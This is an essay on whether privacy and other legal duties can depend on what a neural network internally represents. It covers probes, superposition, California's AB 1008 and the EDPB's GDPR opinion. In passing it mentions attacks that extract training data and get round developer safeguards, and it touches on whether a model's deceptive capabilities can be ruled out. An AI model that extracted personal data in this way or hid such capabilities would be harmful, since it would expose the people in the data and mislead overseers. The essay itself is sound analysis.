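# Can legal duties be defined by what a model internally represents?

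## What it means for a model to represent something, and how a law can refer to it

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots, image generators and face-matching systems is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose constants a computer sets by working through examples. The finished network may produce a person's address or the recipe for a poison even though nobody typed either into it. Some legislatures, courts and regulators now attach legal duties to what a model holds in this way. Other rules instead govern what the model can do, what it outputs or how its developer built it.

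A legislature might require a developer to "delete any encoding of this person" on request, or forbid the release of "a model that contains this knowledge", such as how to make a virus spread faster. To comply with either rule, the developer has to know what must be true of the model. This is easy to determine for a database, because a record is stored in a known place, which is empty after deletion. A trained network has no records of that sort, so the answer depends on what "encoding" and "contains" mean for a very large set of numbers.

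### Weights, activations and embeddings

*The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2025), an essay on copyright by a computer scientist and a law professor, describes a network as layers of connected nodes. Training sets the strength of each connection. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The model computes everything else by combining the weights with an input.

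A toy face-matching model with four weights shows the difference. It takes two measurements from a photograph, the distance between the eyes and the length of the nose, and turns them into two new numbers:

- 2 × eyes − 1 × nose
- 1 × eyes + 1 × nose

The weights are 2, −1, 1 and 1. A photograph of Ana measures 3 and 2, so the model computes (4, 5). Those two numbers are activations, temporary values for this one photograph. Here they are also the model's final output, so the company can save them as an embedding that stands for Ana's face. A later photograph of Ana measures 3.1 and 2 and gives (4.2, 5.1), which is very close to the saved embedding. A photograph of Ben measures 2 and 3 and gives (1, 5), which is three units away from it. The matching software compares only these distances.

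Ana's stored embedding is a conventional record, and the company can erase it. Her activations disappear when the computation ends. The weights are a harder case because they are the same four numbers for Ana, Ben and every stranger who walks past the camera, and erasing Ana's embedding does not change them. If her photographs were among the training examples, they slightly changed all four numbers, as did everyone else's, so no single weight is specific to her.

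Real models can have billions of weights or more, and many layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A language model turns each word or part of a word into an embedding, passes the embeddings through its layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. With so many weights, a model can hold far more about a single training example than the toy model could. Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece.

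### Features, and why neurons make poor evidence

Researchers call each slot in a layer's list of activations a neuron. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept, and some neurons do match a single concept, but many do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming code and proper names, depending on context.

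Most researchers now prefer the feature as their unit of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The simplest such structure is a direction. The classic example comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result near the list for "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" works as a direction for gender, and each word's embedding lies at some point along it.

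Directions don't have to line up with neurons, and a network can have more directions than neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains this by the pigeonhole principle, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, showed this happening in very small networks. The researchers gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 90 per cent of inputs, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

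With the corners labelled A to E, the pentagon has these coordinates:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all five features. Suppose a court orders the developer to remove feature B, and an engineer tries to comply by switching off neuron 1. This removes feature A and damages C, D and E, but most of B survives in neuron 2. Sharing neurons also means that different combinations of features can look identical. If B and E occur together at full strength, their lists add up to (0.62, 0), which is exactly what A alone would give at strength 0.62. The network can still work because each feature is rarely present, so two features rarely occur together.

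It is still unclear how far large models work this way. Barez and colleagues call superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, a hypothesis rather than an established fact about large language models, because a single neuron can respond to several features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. They also list concepts that do not lie along straight directions. A statute that defined "encoding" as a neuron or a direction would write an unsettled scientific hypothesis into law.

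### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Investigators have two common tools for finding features. A probe looks for one property that the investigator has picked in advance. The investigator runs many inputs through the model, records the activations h for each, labels each input (is the person in this photograph over forty?), and trains a small classifier on the results. The usual linear version computes

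p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list as long as h, w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, b shifts the threshold, and σ converts the total into a probability. Suppose training produces w = (1, −1) and b = 2. Ana's activations (4, 5) give 4 − 5 + 2 = 1, so p = 0.73. Ben's activations (1, 5) give 1 − 5 + 2 = −2, so p = 0.12. The probe therefore classifies Ana as over forty and Ben as under forty. Because w is a direction, a successful probe also yields a candidate feature.

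*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), an early statement of the method, stresses that probes do not change the model and measure only how well a linear classifier can separate the groups at a given layer. A probe on a language model can still score well just by memorizing which words carry which label. Researchers therefore run control tasks, described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which they assign labels to words at random and check whether the probe does just as well. If it does, the high score came from the probe's own learning rather than from what the model represents.

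A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that takes the activations h, turns them into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where D is the part that rebuilds. The left-hand term punishes bad reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, and the constant λ sets how heavily they count, so the cheapest solution explains each input with few entries. Afterwards a person, or another AI model, looks at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly and guesses what it stands for. On the pentagon, an ideal sparse autoencoder would turn (0.31, 0.95) into "B, and nothing else". It would also turn (0.62, 0) into "A", even when B and E had produced it, because one entry of 0.62 costs less than two entries of 1. Sparse autoencoders have recovered millions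 of features from large models, though many of these may be illusory, as Barez and colleagues warn.

### Four meanings of "represents"

A statute about what a model "represents", "encodes" or "contains" has to choose between claims that researchers often fail to distinguish. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, concedes that even its authors may not all accept a single concept of representation. Four claims matter for legal purposes.

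The weakest sense of representing X is that an investigator can decode X from the model's internal state. On the loosest view Baker and colleagues describe, any state that depends statistically on a thing represents it, so a person's heart rate represents excitement. Nobody could comply with a deletion duty defined this way, because a chatbot's activations differ depending on whether the prompt contains Ana's name, even if the name never occurred in training, and a probe could detect the difference. The duty is presumably meant to cover facts about Ana that the weights add, meaning those that appear in the activations although the prompt did not supply them.

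What can be decoded also depends on the decoder. Baker and colleagues make the comparison with an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for someone who has the key and the means to use it. A decoder can also supply the content itself. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI by arguing that a toothpick contains the day's lead article, given precise enough instructions for measuring the toothpick and translating the result. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that such instructions could "find" any text, so the article is in the instructions. Control tasks for probes guard against the same mistake of attributing the decoder's content to the thing being decoded.

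A stronger claim is that the model represents X in a specific place, such as a particular layer, set of neurons or direction in its activations. Investigators look for that place by altering activations at one location after another and noting which changes affect the answer. However, large networks often hold several copies of the same information, and Barez and colleagues caution that the place with the strongest effect may carry only a small part of the mechanism. In their example, researchers found a single direction that steers a chatbot towards or away from refusing a request, but there may be other structures for refusal that nobody has found yet.

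The claim that a model uses X is a causal claim. The standard test is to find a direction for X with a probe, remove it from the activations, and measure whether the model's performance changes. A probe can decode a property perfectly even when that property makes no difference to any output, which matters most in discrimination law. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises using probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts of a network are causally linked to a concept, and confirming those hypotheses by other means.

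Finally, a model may represent X in the sense that someone can recover X from it. *Readout Representation* (2025) proposes to define representation by what one can recover from features, regardless of what caused them. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation also belongs here, since it deliberately covers reconstruction by any means. They reserve "extraction" for the narrower case in which a user sets out to make the model generate the copy, and use "regurgitation" for any generated copy, intended or not.

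None of these claims guarantees the others. Ana's age may be decodable from her embedding even though the matching software never uses it and nobody can rebuild her photograph from the embedding's two numbers. A language model may reproduce a newspaper article at length even though nobody can locate the article in its weights. Of the four, recovery seems the most workable basis for a deletion duty, because an outsider can repeat the test for it. The drafter would still have to specify who must be able to recover X, with what access to the model, and at what expense.

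### Five kinds of duty

Drafters can tie a duty to a model without referring to its internals. This table gives one invented sentence for each way of tying a duty to a model.

| Kind of duty | Illustrative provision | What a breach depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "A developer shall delete from its models any encoding of a person who so requests." | What the weights or a stored embedding encode |
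| Capability | "No developer shall release a model that enables a novice to make a nerve agent." | What somebody can make the model do |
| Output | "An operator shall pay damages for each reply that reproduces a substantial part of a protected song." | What the model in fact produced |
| Purpose | "No person shall sell a model designed or adapted to infer union membership." | What somebody made, adapted or used the model for |
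| Process | "Before training, a developer shall filter medical records from the data and keep a log of the filtering." | What steps the developer took and recorded |

The duties are harder to separate in practice than in the table. A ban on releasing "a model that contains this knowledge" reads as a content duty, but it works as a capability duty if the regulator enforces it by grading the model's answers to questions. The same model can comply with one duty and violate the other. A developer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about viruses changes its outputs but may leave the knowledge in place. Conversely, a model may work out a dangerous procedure from harmless textbook material without having memorised any document that describes the procedure.

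US copyright law already has a rule about what an object contains that depends on what can be recovered from it. The Copyright Act defines copies as objects from which a work "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". Cooper and Grimmelmann read this as a functional definition, under which an object in any format is a copy if somebody can reconstruct enough of the work from it. On their reading, a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it, whether or not the copy infringes. Much of the definition's appeal as a template is that it doesn't refer to neurons or directions.

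### Presence, location and absence

An enforcer may have to establish that a model contains certain content, where in the model that content is, or that it is no longer there. Showing that the content is present supports a finding of breach. Its location matters when the remedy is to remove it and keep the rest of the model, but hardly matters when the remedy is to destroy the model or retrain it from scratch. A regulator who has ordered a deletion needs some basis for concluding that the content is gone before closing the case.

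Presence is the easiest to establish, because one good example is enough. If a model outputs a long passage of a news article that the prompt did not contain, the match is too close to be chance, and nobody needs to inspect the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with the detection of black holes, which astronomers infer from nearby radiation. Establishing location requires access that outsiders often lack. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods need the model's weights and activations, which the developers of the most powerful models often keep private.

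Absence is by far the hardest to show, because it requires that every search would fail, across all prompts, layers and decoders, whereas presence requires only one successful search. A failed search may simply have been too weak. Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no leak. That result is compatible, at the usual 5 per cent level, with a true leak rate of about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day would leak about 3,000 times a day. Someone trying to cause a leak would also choose prompts deliberately rather than at random. Cooper and Grimmelmann report that some memorised text comes out only after a long prompt, so a tester who used 50 tokens (words or parts of words) could pass a model that fails at 100.

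Filters around a model make the problem worse because they hide content without removing it. The essay's analogy is Google Books, which shows searchers snippets of scanned pages but permanently withholds one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. Google's database still contains the withheld parts.

Examining a model's internals can also fail to reveal a concept that the model represents. A linear probe's training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, so a low score is seldom the fault of the training procedure. But the investigator may have probed the wrong layer, used too few examples, or looked for a linear direction when the model encodes the property in another form. Baker and colleagues make the same point about brain scans, where failing to decode something does not show that the information is missing. Sparse autoencoders can miss a concept because of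 the text they were trained on. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders trained on general text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while others trained on chat-formatted text did. An auditor using the first kind would have wrongly reported the concept missing.

Barez and colleagues accept that behavioural tests can confirm only presence, and they list verifying absence among the tasks that require understanding the mechanism. Orgad and colleagues similarly ask whether anybody can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Both groups describe a need that present methods often don't meet, since, as Barez and colleagues also concede, an analysis may find one internal pathway behind a behaviour and miss others.

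The strongest argument that a model does not contain something is that it was never trained on it. In Cooper and Grimmelmann's example, a model trained only on oil paintings of famous landmarks cannot have memorised a photograph of Abraham Lincoln riding a seahorse, and no prompt will change that. A developer with complete records of the training data can make this argument about any particular document without examining the model's internals. The argument does not cover knowledge that the model could derive from other material, and it does not help a developer who did train on the document and now has to show that the model no longer contains it.

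## California's AB 1008: personal information inside AI systems

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), a 2018 law that voters strengthened in 2020, lets Californians see the personal information a business has collected about them, correct it and ask for its deletion. Personal information means, roughly, any information that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or household. In 2024 the state legislature amended this definition with Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008), which lists AI systems among the formats in which personal information can exist. An early draft of the bill referred to a model's weights, but the enacted text refers to what a system can output.

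### How the wording changed

The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chaired the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In April 2024 she had proposed a public register of companies that train AI on personal data. Committee staff analysed that earlier bill in *Data Digesters Registration Act* (2024). They wrote that every piece of training data influences every connection in a network, so a developer can remove data only by retraining the model from scratch. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had taken four to seven months to train. They concluded that training therefore seemed to interfere with several CCPA rights.

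The Assembly passed AB 1008 in May 2023 as a bill to protect the western Joshua tree, according to the documents collected in CalMatters' *AB 1008* (2024). In June 2024 Bauer-Kahan replaced the whole text. Under the new version, personal information could exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks", as well as in compressed and encrypted files. The new version also narrowed the CCPA's exemption for publicly available information to exclude anything a company had scraped from websites in bulk.

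The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), a staff analysis for the hearing on 2 July, gives both sides' arguments. Bauer-Kahan argued that language models can reproduce long passages of their training data and work much like zip files, so a business could use one to pass personal information to a buyer. A coalition of industry associations answered that weights "do not contain personal data" and that treating them as personal information would make deletion requests difficult or impossible to fulfil. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the phrase about weights and drop the scraping provision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025.

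### What "capable of outputting" requires

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2024), as enacted, provides that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The June draft would have supported a pure content duty, because under it information could exist in the weights whatever the model did with it. The final wording adds a condition about behaviour, which moves the test from presence in the weights towards recovery, in the terms used earlier.

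The enacted sentence still places the information inside the system. It describes formats in which information "can exist", and the ability to output information only determines which systems count as such a format. The result is a content duty that uses a capability to test whether information is present. The word "can" matters because a system can count as a format without containing a particular person's information, so a chatbot that outputs Ben's address does not necessarily contain Ana's.

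Assembly staff read the words more narrowly. In the final floor analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, they quoted a dictionary that defines information as the communication or reception of knowledge. They reasoned that a system that cannot communicate personal information does not contain any. On this reading, a business could comply with a deletion request by stopping its system from outputting the information. This is hard to reconcile with the staff's other examples. They accepted that an encrypted file contains personal information even when a person looking at it cannot read it, yet such a file communicates no more than a filtered chatbot does.

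Neither the bill nor the CCPA defines an AI system. A product usually combines a model with other software, such as filters and web search. If "system" means the whole product, adding a filter could take the product outside the definition even though the model's weights have not changed. A chatbot that finds Ana's address through a web search can also output it even if the weights hold nothing about her. Under this reading, the capability test alone cannot show whether the weights hold personal information.

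### The agency, the industry and the Future of Privacy Forum

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA alongside the state attorney general, supported the bill as a restatement of existing law. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024), the agency's deputy director for policy, advised its board that personal information in an AI system is still personal information. Businesses would therefore have to limit their use of it to what is necessary and answer requests to access, correct or delete it. Mahoney cited researchers at Indiana University who had given ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters and could then extract such details from it. Mahoney does not discuss whether the information sits in the weights, or what a business would have to do to delete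 it.

The industry coalition asked the governor for a veto in the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan) California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2024). Its members agreed that the CCPA already protected personal information in any format, and objected only to calling an AI system a format. They feared that this wording would bring trained weights back into the law, and wrote that weights are "just numbers" containing no personal information. They quoted Hamburg's data protection authority, which had taken a similar view. But every digital file consists of numbers, so this doesn't show that weights contain no personal information. That depends on whether somebody can recover the information from them.

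The coalition's objection to the zip-file comparison was stronger. Bauer-Kahan had relied on a research paper, *Language Modeling Is Compression*. As the California Chamber of Commerce pointed out, that paper is about using an already trained model to compress other files. The compressed file holds the spreadsheet's contents, and the model is used to compress and decompress it. The paper does not show that the weights are a compressed copy of the training data. Bauer-Kahan's worry does not depend on the paper, however, because a seller could deliberately train a model on customer records until the model had memorised them.

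The Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit, took no side in its letter to the governor. It warned that the enacted wording "may still apply" to weights, and that the bill's effects would depend on the difference between a model and a system. It also noted that both camps could be right, since a model may reproduce some personal information although nobody could reconstruct the full training set from it. After the governor signed the bill, three of the Forum's staff, Francis, Do and Gray, wrote in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that if models do contain personal information, a company that buys or licenses one would take on the same obligations as a company that buys a large database of personal records.

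### One person's requests

Suppose Ana Ortiz gives a company's chatbot her home address while arranging a delivery, and the company later trains a new model on its chat logs. A stranger types "Ana Ortiz lives at", and the new model completes the sentence with her correct address. The model can't search the web, so the address came from its weights.

Ana first asks for access. The CCPA entitles her to the specific pieces of information the company has collected about her. The company can easily copy the chat log for her, but for the weights it would have to discover everything the model can output about her. Engineers could try many prompts and report the results, but the list might be incomplete and some of the answers would be invented. An output filter would not help, and on the Assembly staff's reading it might even defeat the request, because a model that can no longer output the address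 would no longer contain anything to disclose.

Then Ana moves and asks the company to correct her address. To correct the weights, the company would have to make them produce the new address however someone phrases the question. It could fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), but the model might then complete "Ana Ortiz lives at" correctly and still give the old address when asked where to send her parcel. A filter could block the old address or replace it with the new one, but either would hide the error from users without correcting the weights.

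Finally Ana asks for deletion. The Assembly staff listed four ways to comply, which affect the weights differently:

| Method | What the company changes | What happens to the address in the current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter inputs and outputs | The software around the model | It stays |
| Exclude Ana's data from training | The next model | It stays, but never enters the next model |
| Fine-tune the model | Some or all of the weights | It may stay in a form that other prompts can reach |
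| Edit the weights directly | Selected weights | It may stay wherever the edit missed it |

The same consultant had written in the April analysis that removal was impossible without retraining. The August list resolves that difficulty by calling only for the system to stop outputting the information. It does not explain how a company would prove that an edited model no longer holds the information.

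If a regulator decided that the weights themselves contain Ana's address, a filter might not be enough. Francis and colleagues point out that a company has to keep a piece of information in order to screen for it, so filtering out Ana's address would require a list with her address on it. The company could instead store a scrambled code computed from the address, but the code would match only one exact wording. Anyone who obtains the model without the filter could also extract the address. Retraining without her data would solve both problems, but at GPT-4's estimated pace it would take longer than the 90-day maximum the CCPA allows for answering a request.

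Ana's position is weaker if the company scraped her address from a website. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff described the deletion right as covering information a business collected from the consumer, and a scraped page does not come from her. If the address appeared in a government record, or the company reasonably believed that Ana had made it public, it is not personal information under the CCPA. The scraping provision that Bauer-Kahan dropped targeted this exemption. Since most large language models are trained mainly on web text, dropping it may have hurt consumers more than the change from weights to outputs.

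### Should privacy law apply only to outputs?

Some critics argue that privacy law should ignore what models contain. *LLMs Are Not Databases* (Stout, 2026), a brief from the think tank International Center for Law and Economics, argues that weights encode probabilities about language and hold no retrievable records. In its view, a privacy harm occurs only when a system reveals something about an identifiable person, so the law should regulate that event.

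Some of the evidence for this view comes from tests of how often models repeat their training text. Stout reports that recent large models, given a snippet of training text, continue it word for word in about 1 to 4 per cent of tests. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues confirmed 604 cases of memorised text, or about 0.1 per cent, among more than 600,000 outputs from the older model GPT-2. Memorised passages tend to appear many times in the training data, so a model is unlikely to repeat a private person's details if they appeared online only once.

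In the legal half of the argument, Stout finds no federal statute that treats a model's weights as a store of personal data. Federal privacy statutes mostly apply to particular businesses, such as hospitals, credit bureaus and video services, and make them liable for misusing or disclosing identifiable information. California's law is broader, but on Stout's account it also regulates business practices rather than weights.

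The low rates offer limited reassurance. The 0.1 per cent is a minimum, because Carlini's team checked only 1,800 of the 600,000 outputs by hand, chosen as likely to contain memorised text, and found it in a third of them. An average over ordinary text is also a poor guide to how often models reproduce addresses and phone numbers, which Stout lists among the strings that models memorise disproportionately. Stout concedes that the usual tests do not measure whether somebody can induce a model to reveal sensitive personal information. The brief also defines memorisation as an event observed in outputs, so it is unsurprising that the risk appears there. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's broader definition, a model can have memorised Ana's address before anybody tries to extract it.

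The best reply is that the CCPA covers keeping information as well as disclosing it. A company must delete Ana's record from a spreadsheet on request even if nobody has opened the file for years. A rule about outputs would also miss the sale that worried Bauer-Kahan, in which a company trains a model on customer records and sells the weights without ever running the model, leaving the buyer to extract the records. The Assembly staff feared that such a seller would avoid having to register as a data broker, the state's term for a business that trades in the personal information of people it doesn't deal with directly. Counting the sale of the weights as a disclosure means accepting that the weights carry the information.

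Stout's brief does not mention AB 1008, which is a serious gap in an account of California law published more than a year after the bill took effect. The brief is right that the statute never names weights, and that an output about a person does not prove that the model memorised anything, since a model may guess or repeat what a user has just typed. These are good reasons to require evidence that the weights supplied the information, but they do not show that the law should apply only after a stranger has received Ana's address.

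### Nearly two years without a test

No published regulation, enforcement action or court ruling appears to have applied the new wording since January 2025. But the agency did finish a large set of rules in 2025, covering automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits, according to Simpson Thacher's *California Privacy, Cybersecurity, and AI Update* (2025). *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025) reports that the part on automated decisions applies to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. That definition depends on how a business uses a system and does not settle what the system's weights contain. MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* reports that an earlier draft would also have required risk assessments for training some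 AI models, including generative ones. The agency later removed the draft's references to artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

The recent enforcement cases in Coblentz's *2026 Spring Privacy Report* (2026) concern more familiar problems, such as online tracking and opt-out requests. In one, a youth sports media company agreed to pay $1.1 million. The nearest court ruling is *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies*, an August 2025 federal case about an AI voice assistant that took pizza orders. The National Law Review reports that the court let the claim proceed because the company could potentially use customers' calls to improve its software. That decision also depended on a capability, but it applied California's wiretapping law, not the CCPA's definition.

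Private lawsuits may not settle the matter soon because they rest on a narrower definition of personal information, as Dinzeo (2026) notes in *CCPA private right of action may be broader than expected*. That leaves the question to the agency and the attorney general. Hintze Law's *California Enacts "genAI" Laws That Introduce New Privacy and Transparency Requirements* (2024) sets out an argument that a model is not personal information if nothing stored in it links to an identifiable person, but describes it as unclear whether either enforcer would accept that argument. A company that answers Ana's deletion request with a filter is relying on a staff analysis that binds neither the agency nor the attorney general.

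## European data protection: when a model itself counts as personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, has no clause about AI models, so whether it applies to a model's weights depends on its general definition of personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority concluded that language models do not meet that definition. Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which includes the EU's national authorities, concluded that some models do, and that developers who claim theirs do not must provide evidence.

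### What makes information personal

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to "an identified or identifiable natural person". It must be about somebody, and it must be possible to tell who that is. Information that fails either condition is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. A company that decides why and how to use personal data, which the GDPR calls a controller, needs a legal basis even to store it. If a model's weights contain personal data, keeping a copy of the model therefore requires a legal basis.

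Whether someone is identifiable depends on which methods of identification are "reasonably likely to be used" by the company that holds the data or by anyone else, given the cost, time and available technology. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, disregards a method that the law prohibits or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour, because the remaining risk of identification is then insignificant. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), gives the example of a library card that shows only a number. The card is personal data for anyone who can look the number up in the library's database.

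### Hamburg's argument that models hold no personal data

HmbBfDI starts from the fact that language models process text as tokens, most of them shorter than a word. In the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied"), the name becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and some of the sentence's tokens also occur in unrelated words. Training adds relationships between tokens. In some contexts, for example, "ller" is more likely than "he" to follow "Mü" ("Mühe" is the German word for effort). The authority regards this as a pattern of the German language that contains no information about a woman called Mia Müller.

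The authority then compares tokens with items that the CJEU has classified as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. In the authority's view, tokens and the learned relationships between them do not, so they do not "relate" to anybody, regardless of what means a company has to identify people.

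Researchers have nevertheless got models to output personal details from their training data. HmbBfDI answers that a plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and that reproducing the data typically takes a targeted attack. Such an attack requires expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to check the results. One research team spent only $200 on 25 million queries, but HmbBfDI objects that this figure omits the researchers' time and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text. It adds that attacks that circumvent a developer's safeguards may be illegal in Germany. Such attacks might therefore not count as a means reasonably likely to be used.

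If the argument is right, a company can store a language model without any duty under the GDPR. Mia can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase what the chatbot outputs about her, but she has no rights over the model itself. A company may also deploy a model whose developer trained it unlawfully. The GDPR would still govern the training, but the only duties left for the finished model would concern its outputs.

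The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file containing Mia's name holds no personal data, because the file stores her name as letters that also occur in other words, and no single letter relates to her. The information lies in the order of the letters. In a language model, it lies in how context affects the next token, and that context can extend well beyond the neighbouring token. If the model reliably continues "Mia Müller lives at" with her real address, and the prompt did not supply the address, the weights link her name to it even though no single token does. Whether such a link exists has to be tested for each person.

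The authority is right that no key can restore the whole training set the way a key restores an encrypted file. But the GDPR protects information about individuals, and a model that has lost nearly everything else can still contain Mia's address. The argument about cost is also weaker than it looks, because Mia can recognise her own address without nine terabytes of text, and the developer already has the training data for a lawful comparison.

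Other German authorities have taken a different view. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that in October 2024 the Baden-Württemberg authority accepted that numbers that encode data may identify a person. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

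### The Board's two-part test

In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers that it does not always do so. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and it can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. This contradicts the central step in Hamburg's argument. The EDPB did not rule out that such a model could be anonymous, and it left national authorities to assess each model by the following steps.

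1. The authority looks at what the developer designed the model to do. A model that imitates one person's voice after fine-tuning on recordings of it is not anonymous, and neither is one built to answer questions about people in its training data. For these models the assessment ends here.
2. For any other model, the authority estimates how likely it is that somebody could extract personal data from the model directly, with little or no use of its query interface.
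3. It estimates how likely it is that somebody could obtain such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.
4. The model is anonymous only if both likelihoods are insignificant for every person whose data went into the training. The authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access.

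The test is whether anyone who might reasonably get access to the model could recover personal data from it, through the weights or through prompts, without disproportionate effort. No one has to locate the data at a particular place in the network.

The standard is strict because it refers to every person. Suppose a developer trains a model on data about ten million people, and no reasonable attack recovers anything about 99.99 per cent of them. Somebody could still obtain data about the other thousand, so the model is not anonymous. An average leak rate, of the kind that critics of California's law cite, is therefore not enough to decide whether a model is anonymous.

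The EDPB also treats output filters differently from the California Assembly staff, who read the law to mean that a system that cannot output an address does not contain it. The EDPB accepts that filters can make it harder to obtain data through queries, but notes that they may give no protection against someone with direct access to the model. An authority may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

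The Board gives no number for "insignificant", and its wording is not entirely consistent. In one passage it asks for evidence that no output relates to the people whose data was used in training. Taken literally, this means a model would fail if it invented a birthday for Mia, even though a wrong guess does not show that the weights held her real one. The Board's final wording, about the likelihood of obtaining personal data from queries, better fits the question of whether the model itself counts as personal data. But the Board also counts inaccurate, statistically inferred information as personal data that somebody might get from a model.

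### What a developer has to document

The Board's list of evidence covers the whole of a model's development:

| Area | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sources | How the developer chose its sources, which ones it excluded, their web addresses and the safeguards applied to each |
| Preparation | Whether anonymous or pseudonymised data would have sufficed, and how the developer reduced and filtered personal data |
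| Training | Steps against overfitting, privacy techniques such as differential privacy, and the ratio of training data to parameters |
| Outputs | Measures that make it harder to obtain training data through queries |
| Testing | Who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results |
| Oversight | Risk assessments, advice from the data protection officer, audits, code reviews and what the developer told deployers about remaining risks |

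Differential privacy means adding carefully measured noise during training so that no single record can change the result much. The tests should cover known attacks, including attempts to discover whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference) and to reconstruct the data from the model (model inversion). The EDPB treats none of the items as conclusive and points out that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks the test included.

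Most of the table describes what the developer did, although the legal question is whether the model contains personal data. Records of the developer's process matter because failing to find personal data in a model is only weak evidence that it contains none.

The burden of proof lies with the developer, because the GDPR's accountability principle requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to anonymise the model, it may find a breach of that principle without having extracted anyone's data. The difficulty of proving that a model contains no personal data therefore weakens the developer's case rather than Mia's. But the developer only has to show that the reasonably likely searches would fail, not every conceivable one.

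### When the training was unlawful

A developer who trained on personal data without a legal basis risks a fine or a temporary limit on its processing. An authority can also order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The developer may be able to avoid this by retraining the model. People whose data was used unlawfully can also request deletion.

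In the EDPB's analysis, whether an unlawfully trained model may still be used depends on whether it still holds personal data. If it does and the developer deploys it, an order to delete the data also prevents the data from being used later. Without such an order, the effect of the unlawful training on later use depends on the case. Many developers rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that weighs a company's interests against those of the people affected. The unlawful training counts against the company in that weighing.

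A different company that deploys the model has its own duty to check beforehand where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people whose data trained the model. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but the Board does not treat this declaration as conclusive.

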